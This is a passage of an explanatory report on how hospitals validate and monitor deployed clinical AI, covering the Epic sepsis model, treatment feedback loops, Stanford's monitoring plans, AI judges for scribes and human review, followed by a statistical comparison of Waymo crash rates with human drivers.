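Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient several times an hour. The first version's inputs included antibiotics, although a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. Part of the gap came from how Epic had labeled sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which are an imprecise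 record of whether and when a patient had it.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For the strictest test, they discarded every prediction made after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

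| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct, which is about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so picking patients at random at that stage would have worked about as well. This doesn't show in the second row, which resembles the usual way of testing such models, because in 85% of the sepsis cases doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

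The strictest test may be a little too harsh. Doctors order lactate tests and fluids for other reasons, so the first order doesn't always mean they suspected sepsis. The team also used each patient's highest score. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, which gave many of them more chances to reach a high score. This may help explain an AUC below 0.5. Epic replied that hospitals using the model with other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*). Both findings could be true, since an alert that comes after the first suspicion may still speed up treatment.

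Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When the team counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90. The second version therefore seems to detect signs of sepsis before doctors act, which the first did not do in Michigan.

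The model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

The new version's alerts were live during the study, and the definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that made it count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that sepsis was no more common than before and that the old version had already been sending alerts. This is somewhat reassuring, though the total could also have stayed steady if alerts prevented some cases and added others. The comparison between versions is less reliable, because the old one was running silently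 by then and could not influence orders.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the problem by testing the second version in shadow mode at three Boston-area hospitals. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUC of 0.86, so live alerts probably don't account for most of the good results elsewhere. But the AUC fell to 0.62 when they tested, hour by hour, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. On that measure there were 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with six when they counted by patient. The hourly figure is closer to what a doctor on the ward would experience. The hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, and doing so might have improved it.

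### Hiding some of the alerts

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for some patients at random and see what happens to them. Feng, Phillips and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically. In the septic shock example, a hospital that did this for a random tenth of its patients would withhold about 20 alerts. About ten of those 20 patients would go into shock, so the hospital would correctly estimate the positive predictive value at 50%.

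But about five of those ten patients would have avoided shock if a doctor had seen the alert. The estimate would also be imprecise, because ten out of 20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 27% to 73%. To estimate the true value to within about ten percentage points, the hospital would need to hide around 100 alerts and accept about 25 preventable cases of shock.

Ansari and colleagues write that the ethical objection to withholding a tool grows as it becomes part of standard care, because patients without it may be at risk or receive less than their fair share of attention. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to test both Epic versions silently, but their hospitals depended on the alerts. Withholding alerts is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether they help, which is usually before or soon after a tool is introduced. By the time a tool has been in use long enough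 for its performance to have declined, the case for withholding it is much weaker.

Withholding alerts also assumes that doctors treat the affected patients as they would have before the tool existed. Doctors who have come to rely on alerts may react more slowly without them.

### Watching only untreated patients

Patients who got no extra treatment still have unaltered outcomes, so a hospital could judge the tool on them alone. The difficulty is that they are mostly the patients whom the tool rated as low-risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a hospital can still detect a decline if it compares predicted and actual risk among patients with similar predictions, instead of tracking an overall figure such as AUC. One of two conditions must also hold:

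- Among patients with the same prediction (and the same values of any other recorded factors that the analysis includes), the doctor's choice to treat has nothing to do with how the patient would fare untreated.
- Doctors do pick out the sicker patients, using signs that are not in the records, but the resulting bias stays the same over time.

Suppose that patients with a predicted risk of 30% really have that risk, but doctors spot and treat the sicker ones, so only 20% of the untreated patients fall ill. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 30% and doctors' habits haven't changed, the true risk has also risen by ten points. But if doctors begin to distrust the tool and rely more on what they see at the bedside, they may treat more of the sickest patients, and the rate could stay at 20% while the true risk rises. In a simulation where doctors' choices changed at the same time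 as the tool's performance declined, the chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%.

When doctors trust an AI too much, a decline in its performance can become harder to detect. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left hardly any untreated high-risk patients to monitor. Detection took much longer when the decline was concentrated among high-risk patients.

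### Adjusting for treatment

A hospital can try to correct the figures by calculation. One method gives more weight to untreated patients of the kinds that doctors usually treat. If doctors leave one in five patients of a certain kind untreated, each untreated patient of that kind counts five times. The method works only if the records contain everything that affects both the treatment decision and the outcome, which nobody can verify. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated, which is less likely the more accurate the tool is, because doctors then have more reason to follow it.

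Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared several charts, with and without such corrections, on their simulated model for unplanned returns to hospital. The uncorrected chart was the fastest to raise an alarm when risk changed for everyone, partly because the recorded positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In other cases it was among the slowest. Assigning follow-up appointments partly at random meant that more patients got one. This sped up detection only when the decline affected patients with an appointment, and slowed it when the decline affected those without. For this model, the researchers considered it reasonable to use ordinary records and a chart that checks for overly extreme predictions. That chart needs no weights, but it still assumes that the records contain every relevant factor.

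Ansari and colleagues correct the performance figures themselves:

corrected positive predictive value = recorded value − (change in event rate caused by the tool) / (share of patients with an alert)

In the septic shock example, doctors gave extra treatment to 20% of patients, which lowered those patients' risk of shock by 25 percentage points on average (50 of 200). The tool therefore lowered the overall rate of shock by five percentage points. The corrected value is 25% + 5%/20% = 50%, which is right.

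The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered the risk by 15 points, the formula would give 40%, and at 35 points it would give 60%. An error of that size could hide a real decline or suggest one that hadn't happened. The method also currently handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit the Epic model, which produces new scores throughout a stay.

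Adding treatment to the model as an input can make the problem worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so an ordinary model may learn that treatment goes with bad outcomes and predict a higher risk for anyone who receives it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate each patient's outcome under a specific treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials. Using ordinary records for this again requires measuring everything that influenced the doctors.

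### Retraining on altered records

Retraining is a common response to a decline in a model's performance, but if the records show a decline that isn't real, retraining can make a sound model faulty. For example, suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk of shock without treatment and a 25% risk with it. The model raises an alert when the predicted risk is above 30%, doctors treat every patient it flags, and the hospital retrains the model each year on the previous year's records.

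| Year | Predicted risk | Alert and treatment | Patients who go into shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | No | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | No | 50% |

After a year of successful treatment, the model predicts a fairly low risk for these patients, so they stop getting the treatment that lowered it. Training on all the records, including one year from before the tool was introduced, only delays the failure. If each year has the same number of patients, the average recorded risk falls to 30% after four years of treatment, and the alerts stop in the fifth.

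Selective testing can create a loop that never corrects itself. Suppose two groups of patients both have a 10% rate of disease, but a model estimates the risk as 12% for the first group and 8% for the second, and the hospital tests only patients above 9%. It finds disease in 10% of the first group and records none in the second because it tests no one there. A model retrained on these records will rate the second group as almost free of disease, so the hospital will still not test it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues cite the same effect in predictive policing, where models retrained on recorded crime kept directing officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

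Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated retraining on untreated patients only, which keeps prevented events out of the training data. While the true risks stayed the same, a simple model remained well calibrated, and the monitoring raised false alarms at about the intended rate of 10%. A more complex model, based on decision trees, triggered false alarms 19% of the time, even though the team recalibrated it at each update. In the septic shock example, this approach would fail because doctors treat every patient with an alert, leaving no untreated high-risk patients to learn from unless the hospital withheld some alerts.

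Retraining also affects how soon a hospital learns of a real change. After a large simulated shift in risk, the typical alarm came 80 patients later for a model that kept retraining than for one that stayed fixed. After a smaller shift, the alarm went off less than half the time, often because retraining had already repaired the model. The researchers advise using separate patients for updating and monitoring, because checking a model against outcomes it has already learned from can bias the result.

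## How do hospitals organise monitoring?

In many hospitals, nobody is clearly responsible for collecting the labels, reading the charts and acting on alarms. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study of US health systems, found that most institutions used ad hoc methods. One clinical informaticist recalled that staff had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and began by checking each model once a year. In radiology, which has the most FDA-approved AI, Fang and colleagues write that most tools in use still lack robust monitoring.

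Stanford Health Care in California has a more formal system. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's written monitoring plans, which set out what staff measure, when they review it, who must act if a measure changes, and how.

### Stanford's three kinds of check

The plans cover system integrity, performance and impact. System integrity means that the software runs and that changes to other hospital software haven't disrupted it. Performance means that its outputs stay accurate as medical practice changes. Impact means that clinicians and patients still benefit. A sepsis model can run without errors and predict well but have no impact if nurses have stopped reading its alerts.

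According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the framework by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, engineers are responsible for problems with integrity, data scientists and clinical informaticists for performance, and business analysts and the tool's owners for impact. According to the summary, 12 systems have such monitoring plans. It suggests monthly, quarterly or yearly reviews.

SmartAlert, one of Stanford's predictive systems, aims to reduce unnecessary blood tests by predicting which results will stay stable and alerting doctors that a repeat may not be needed. Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (2025, *SmartAlert*) tested it on complete blood counts in a randomised pilot with 9,270 admissions at two hospitals. In the 52 hours after an alert, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts, 15% fewer than the control group's 1.82. The team found no harm on its safety measures.

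According to *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a guide by the software vendor Censinet, Stanford routinely monitors a lab-test predictor, apparently the same tool, by tracking how often doctors accept or override its alerts and collecting their comments. The guide suggests reviewing such a model weekly and a sepsis model hourly. Acceptance is an imperfect measure, but this tool's accuracy is hard to measure because when a doctor accepts an alert and cancels the test, there is no result to compare with the prediction.

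When a measure falls short, a hospital may change the workflow rather than the model. OwnYourAI describes an impact review of another predictive model at Stanford, which flags patients at risk of peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs). Flagged patients were followed up less than required, so the hospital changed the workflow, and more of them were then examined for the disease.

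Stanford's inpatient hospice screen is a generative system. A language model reads patients' records and flags people who may be suitable for hospice care. It runs on ChatEHR, a platform that Stanford built to connect language models to its health records. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe how the hospital monitors such automated tasks:

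- **Integrity:** The system logs delays and errors for every job. Staff also periodically extract the records of some reference patients again, to see whether the data reaching the model have changed.
- **Performance:** Clinicians label a set of reference cases, and staff rerun the model on them whenever its vendor updates or withdraws it. The results help them decide whether to switch models. Clinicians also record whether they agree with each flag, and for the hospice screen 81% of this feedback was positive.
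- **Impact:** Staff count what happens next. Of the flagged patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable, 20% got a referral to inpatient hospice care.

Clinicians can respond to a flag with "Not relevant", and Censinet reports that Stanford adjusts or retires the screen if the share of these responses passes a set threshold. After a review of all three kinds of measure, the hospital expanded the screen's use.

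The 81% is roughly a positive predictive value, so it doesn't measure how many suitable patients the screen missed. How high the figure should be also depends on the task. For a similar screen that looks for infections after surgery, Stanford's target is that 10% of flags are real infections, because the screen is meant to miss very few.

### When the output is free text

The hospice screen always does the same task, so clinicians can write the correct answers in advance. ChatEHR also has a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient's record. When Shah, Ambers and colleagues sorted about 12 weeks of queries, they found 849 clusters of medical tasks, too many to build a reference set for each. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring the capabilities that many tasks share instead of monitoring each task. At Stanford, a single check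 on summarising would cover about 30% of queries.

A summary can contain both right and wrong statements, so sensitivity and specificity don't apply in the usual way. The Stanford team checked summaries for claims that the patient's record did not support. In a sample of 719, half of the summaries had at least two such claims. The average summary contained 0.73 claims that appeared nowhere in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. At that rate, clinicians received about 16,600 unsupported claims in 12 weeks. In the pilot, typical errors were events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values and actions credited to the wrong person.

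Many of these errors were probably harmless, but the count doesn't separate them from dangerous ones. It also leaves out omissions because it covers only what the summary contains, so a summary that failed to mention a serious drug allergy could get a perfect score.

Users' ratings are not enough for monitoring. Only about 5% of users gave any feedback, and two thirds of it was positive. A doctor who asks for a summary to avoid reading a long record can't easily notice what the summary leaves out. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* also argues that complaints and reports of serious incidents are insufficient on their own, partly because people change how they phrase requests as they get used to a model.

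### When one model grades another

Clinicians can't read everything these systems write. One vendor's software alone drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. Developers and hospitals therefore use AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about how reliable these judges are.

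Judges are much better at detecting a wrong statement than a missing one. Across eight judge designs, they detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. For example, a judge could easily pass a note in which an AI scribe, which drafts notes from recorded visits, left out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if the chest pain returned. Having the judge check each fact in the transcript against the note partly corrected this weakness.

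In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that rewords its judge's instructions therefore can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

Adding more judges may not help, because they can miss the same errors, as the networks in Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model did with some bleeds. In one evaluation of a system for children's medicine, judges agreed with each other more than with doctors. When asked for a pass or fail, they passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe.

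These weaknesses matter more when a team uses the scores to choose which version of a scribe to deploy. If the judge can't detect omissions, the team may choose a version that omits more. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want independent clinical evidence for any change based on a judge's scores. Much of the research they cite consists of recent preprints, but their concern is reasonable. In one review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no validation by human experts.

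### Has the system changed, or the judge?

If a judge passed 90% of a scribe's notes in January and 96% in June, the scribe may have improved. The judge may also have become more lenient, perhaps because the vendor updated its underlying model, or the visits may have become simpler. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend two checks that together help separate these explanations.

In the first, the judge grades a fixed set of old notes again. The notes haven't changed, so any change in their scores, beyond the judge's usual variation from run to run, must come from the judge. Clinicians have already labelled these notes, so staff can also see whether the judge has moved closer to the clinicians' verdicts or further away. In the second check, clinicians review a random sample of new notes without seeing the judge's verdicts. For a pass rate that has risen from 90% to 96%, the results might point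 to these causes:

| Judge's scores on the old notes | Errors that clinicians find in new notes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | As many as before | The judge is more lenient |
| Unchanged | Fewer | The scribe is better, or the visits are simpler |
| Unchanged | More | The scribe is worse in a way the judge misses |
| Higher | More | The judge is more lenient and the scribe is worse |

To tell whether better notes come from a better scribe or from simpler visits, the hospital could run the current scribe on recordings of old visits and have clinicians compare the new notes with the originals. Fixed sets of old cases aren't enough on their own to test the judge or the scribe, because they don't include kinds of patients who have only recently started to arrive.

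If the judge can block notes, clinicians need to review both accepted and rejected notes. Suppose it accepts 950 of 1,000 notes and rejects 50. Clinicians read all 50 rejected notes and find serious errors in 30. They also read 100 of the accepted notes and find serious errors in four, which suggests about 38 among all 950. The judge agrees with clinicians on about 94% of notes but has caught only 30 of roughly 68 bad ones, or 44%. Clinicians find the bad notes it missed by reviewing accepted notes, and the 20 sound notes it blocked by reviewing rejected ones.

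The sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, as four errors are compatible with about 10 to 94 bad notes among the 950. The hospital could narrow this range by adding new reviews each month. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest plotting disagreements between the judge and clinicians on a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart.

### Seven versions of one agent

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) followed seven versions of Hyperscribe, a generative system, in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. Hyperscribe listens to a visit and turns the conversation into entries in the patient's health record, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe.

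Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, about 90% of them from real visits, with two clinicians working separately on each case. Every version of Hyperscribe then wrote ten notes per case, and an automated scoring agent graded them. The median score rose from 84% for the first version to about 95% for the later ones.

Almost all of the gain came with the fifth version, which used newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic and had a median of 94.7%. The second, third and fourth versions had better prompts, stricter data formats and a new way of detecting instructions in the conversation, but their medians stayed between 83% and 84%. The researchers conclude that the newer models contributed more than their own engineering. A vendor's update can therefore affect performance more than months of local work, and the next update may not be an improvement.

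Some notes can also be very bad even when the median score is high. The later versions' scores still had a standard deviation of about 28 points. If most notes scored around 92%, roughly one in ten would have to score near zero to produce that much spread. Hospitals would want to know what went wrong in those notes, which the median doesn't show.

Clinicians who used Hyperscribe at work noticed problems that the scoring could not detect. Of their 107 comments over three months, 22 concerned the controls and workflow. One clinician who had paused a recording could not stop it without first resuming it. The scoring covered only finished notes, so a version with this fault could still have scored 100%. The team redesigned the controls. Other comments described errors in the notes, such as a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems recorded as her own. The researchers also give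 an example of a problem that needed longer investigation, in which one patient's data contaminated another's with no clear cause. Tests that run one case at a time would probably not reveal this problem.

Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. The researchers take this as evidence that their process works. It may well be, but the comments came from early adopters, and the percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Clinicians may also have stopped reporting faults they had already reported. The number of faults per 1,000 visits would be a better measure.

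### One external validation, or repeated local ones?

A hospital that buys a tool can rely on external validation, a test at a hospital that did not develop the tool. Or it can do recurring local validation, testing the tool on its own patients before use, at set intervals and after important changes. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review, recommends evidence from settings similar to the hospital's own, followed by periodic review.

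Grampian's experience with Mia, the breast-screening AI, supports local validation before use and again after every change. No single test elsewhere would have shown both the unsuitable threshold and the later effect of the machines' software update. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* reports that CathEF, which uses X-ray video of the heart's arteries to estimate how well the heart pumps, was less accurate when the blockage causing the heart attack was in the right coronary artery. Its accuracy at a given hospital therefore depends partly on which blockages the patients there have. The platform's developers warn against assuming that results from one site will hold at another.

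External validation is still useful because it can be larger and more independent than any evaluation a single hospital could run, and a poor result is a good reason not to buy the system.

The main objection to local validation is that small hospitals can't afford it. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost of monitoring are a problem for health systems with limited resources. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) writes that most health systems don't yet have the staff or funding to monitor comprehensively. It describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. Stanford has such people, along with faculty and students to advise them, but a rural hospital may have no data scientist.

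In the Hyperscribe study, clinicians' time cost more than three times as much as computing. The clinicians spent 919 hours on the project, which comes to about $92,000 at the $100 an hour that the study's figures imply. Computing for all seven versions cost $25,334, or about $3,600 per version. Most of the clinicians' work does not need to be repeated, because later versions can use the same criteria. A language model wrote an alternative set of criteria for all 823 cases for about $14, but a hospital would still need clinicians to check that such criteria cover what matters.

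The benefits are harder to estimate. Shah, Ambers and colleagues value the ChatEHR chat window at about $2.2 million a year, against about $20,000 for language models plus staff time. They assume that each query saves ten minutes of a doctor's time, though they acknowledge that minutes saved in fragments often can't be used for other work. The estimate also leaves out any time doctors spend checking summaries for errors.

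Small hospitals also have too few patients to evaluate software quickly, a problem that more money would not solve. An evaluator needs roughly 138 patients with the condition to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. A hospital that sees 30 patients with brain bleeds a month reaches that number in under five months, but one that sees three a month needs almost four years. By then the vendor will probably have changed the software several times.

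A small hospital can still run some checks itself. It can track how many patients a tool flags, look for missing data and test the tool after each software or scanner update, since large faults such as Mia's show up quickly. It can also choose a few measures carefully. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a panel that rated possible measures for an AI scribe by importance and feasibility. Free software such as PACS-AI saves the licence fee, but each hospital still has to connect it to its own network and image archive and needs access to a powerful graphics processor.

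### Sharing the work

To measure accuracy itself, small hospitals need to pool their cases, for example in a shared registry. Twenty hospitals that each see three bleeds a month would together collect 138 cases in just over two months.

A registry's pooled average can hide a failure at one hospital, just as a hospital's average can hide a failure in a small group of patients. The registry therefore has to report results by hospital, scanner and software version, even though the numbers for each will be small. A fault that affects every hospital with the same scanner should then show up much sooner in the registry than it would at any single hospital.

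Shared monitoring of this kind is still at an early stage. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, said ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use and was looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI and has begun to receive them, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a federated service in which patient records would stay at each hospital, but tests it only in simulation. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* argues that hospitals could collaborate on monitoring language models without sharing data or the models themselves, provided they all log and document their use of the models in the same way.

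*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, calls for low-cost surveillance of devices whose unpredictable behaviour emerges only after release. Targeting these devices makes sense if money is short, but it requires knowing in advance which ones they are.

### Who can switch the system off?

An alarm protects patients only if someone has the authority to act on it. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advises hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes between the decisions to override a single output, to suspend the tool across a unit and to bring it back into use. A nurse or doctor at the bedside may need to override an output within seconds, while the decision to bring the tool back can wait for evidence.

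Censinet recommends that a tool's technical and clinical owners be able to disable it without waiting for a committee. To restore it, they would need evidence that the cause of the problem is fixed, a successful period in shadow mode and the clinical owner's approval. Requiring more to restore a tool than to suspend it makes sense, provided care is safe without the tool.

That condition doesn't always hold. Staff may have come to rely on the tool, and switching off an AI judge that blocks unsafe notes would let those notes through. Hospitals therefore need to test the fallback in advance. Morley and colleagues call for a plan to remove a failing system safely, which would also apply if technical support ended, for instance because the vendor went out of business.

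It helps if the people with authority follow the monitoring evidence themselves. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Stanford's chief medical information officer says senior executives sit on the AI governance committees instead of sending delegates, and he stresses ending unsuccessful uses of AI quickly.

As a simpler safeguard, many hospitals have a clinician review every output. Schabacker doubts that this gives much protection when the review is nominal. A hospital can require a doctor to look at each X-ray that an AI has read, but a brief glance doesn't show how often doctors catch the AI's serious errors. The AI's errors can also mislead the reviewer. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

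Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, such as someone looking for drift across many cases. A hospital needs both, because a radiologist who reads one scan at a time can't easily notice that a tool's miss rate has doubled.

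*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists records of edits and overrides among the data that routine use produces. These records can't show whether doctors' review of a tool's output works. If doctors almost never override a tool, it may be very accurate, or they may not be checking its output carefully.

If a tool is wrong on 4% of 10,000 scans, reviewers who catch 90% of its errors leave 40 uncorrected, while reviewers who catch 30% leave 280. The hospital's policy and paperwork would look the same in both cases. To estimate its reviewers' catch rate, the hospital could have a second radiologist read 500 random scans without seeing the AI's output or the first doctor's report. About 20 of those scans should contain an AI error. If the first doctor had caught 14 of the 20, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%.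 Adding scans with known AI errors would give a more precise estimate sooner, as long as the reviewers couldn't tell which scans they were.

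## How many miles show that a driverless car is safe?

The number of miles needed depends on how rare the type of crash is and on the record the car has to beat. Waymo's fleet now drives enough in a few weeks to compare its rate of crashes with any injury to that of human drivers, but 271 million miles have not quite been enough to compare deaths.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. Its true death rate could still be well above zero, because even a fairly dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of a clean record is:

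(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

An evaluator can look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives three million miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is one per million miles. At any higher rate, it would have had less than a one in 20 chance of driving that far without one. This calculation assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, which is doubtful for a car whose software keeps changing.

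In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the formula to work out how far a fleet would have to drive. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show a rate no higher than that, a fleet would need to drive about 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At a confidence level of 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

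The figures above assume a perfect record. A fleet with a death rate close to that of human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate that rate to within 20%. It would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is 20% safer than human drivers, and 215 billion miles if it were only 5% safer.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. That still holds, but they assumed fleets of about a hundred cars. In March, Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months. Waymo's cars also seem to be much safer than human drivers, and a large difference takes far fewer miles to show than a small one.

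### Waymo's own figures

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Waymo's researchers and covers 56.7 million rider-only miles up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crash data from its reports to the federal regulator. For the human benchmark, they used police reports and state mileage figures, matched to the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo operated.

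Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in all three categories the study tested: crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or a death. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The study also split the crashes into 11 types, and Waymo was not significantly worse than people in any of them, but some types had so few crashes that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

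By June 2026 the total had grown to 271.3 million miles. Waymo compares its injury crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
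| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. A driverless car can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid running a red light.

Waymo had three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Three is a small number, but chance can't explain a gap that wide. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. More data on human drivers would hardly narrow that range, because nearly all of the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's three crashes. However, a mistake in the benchmark could change the result.

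### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 crash reports that driverless car companies filed for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

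They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of those involved a Waymo without a human driver.

Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million, over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about equal, but Waymo's was based on just two crashes.

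The result depends heavily on which crashes are counted. If the researchers had kept all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes on public roads, its rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, far above the human figure. If they had counted only the 25 they were confident a person would report, it would have been 0.5. Comparing the 7.4 with the human figure would be misleading, because human drivers don't call the police about every minor crash. The researchers' judgement looks reasonable, because the crash reports mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases and 16% of the "no" cases.

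IIHS chose its own method and gathered its own data on human drivers. But Waymo supplied the mileage, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions and redacted parts of nearly all of them. The analysis is therefore an independent check on how Waymo interprets its data, but much less of a check on the data itself.

### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the reports up to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars have been in at least three fatal crashes since then.

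In January 2025 a Tesla, reportedly travelling at 98 miles per hour, hit several vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco. As Hastings and Hastings' *Waymo (AV) accident statistics* recounts, one of them was an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. (A test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety driver.)

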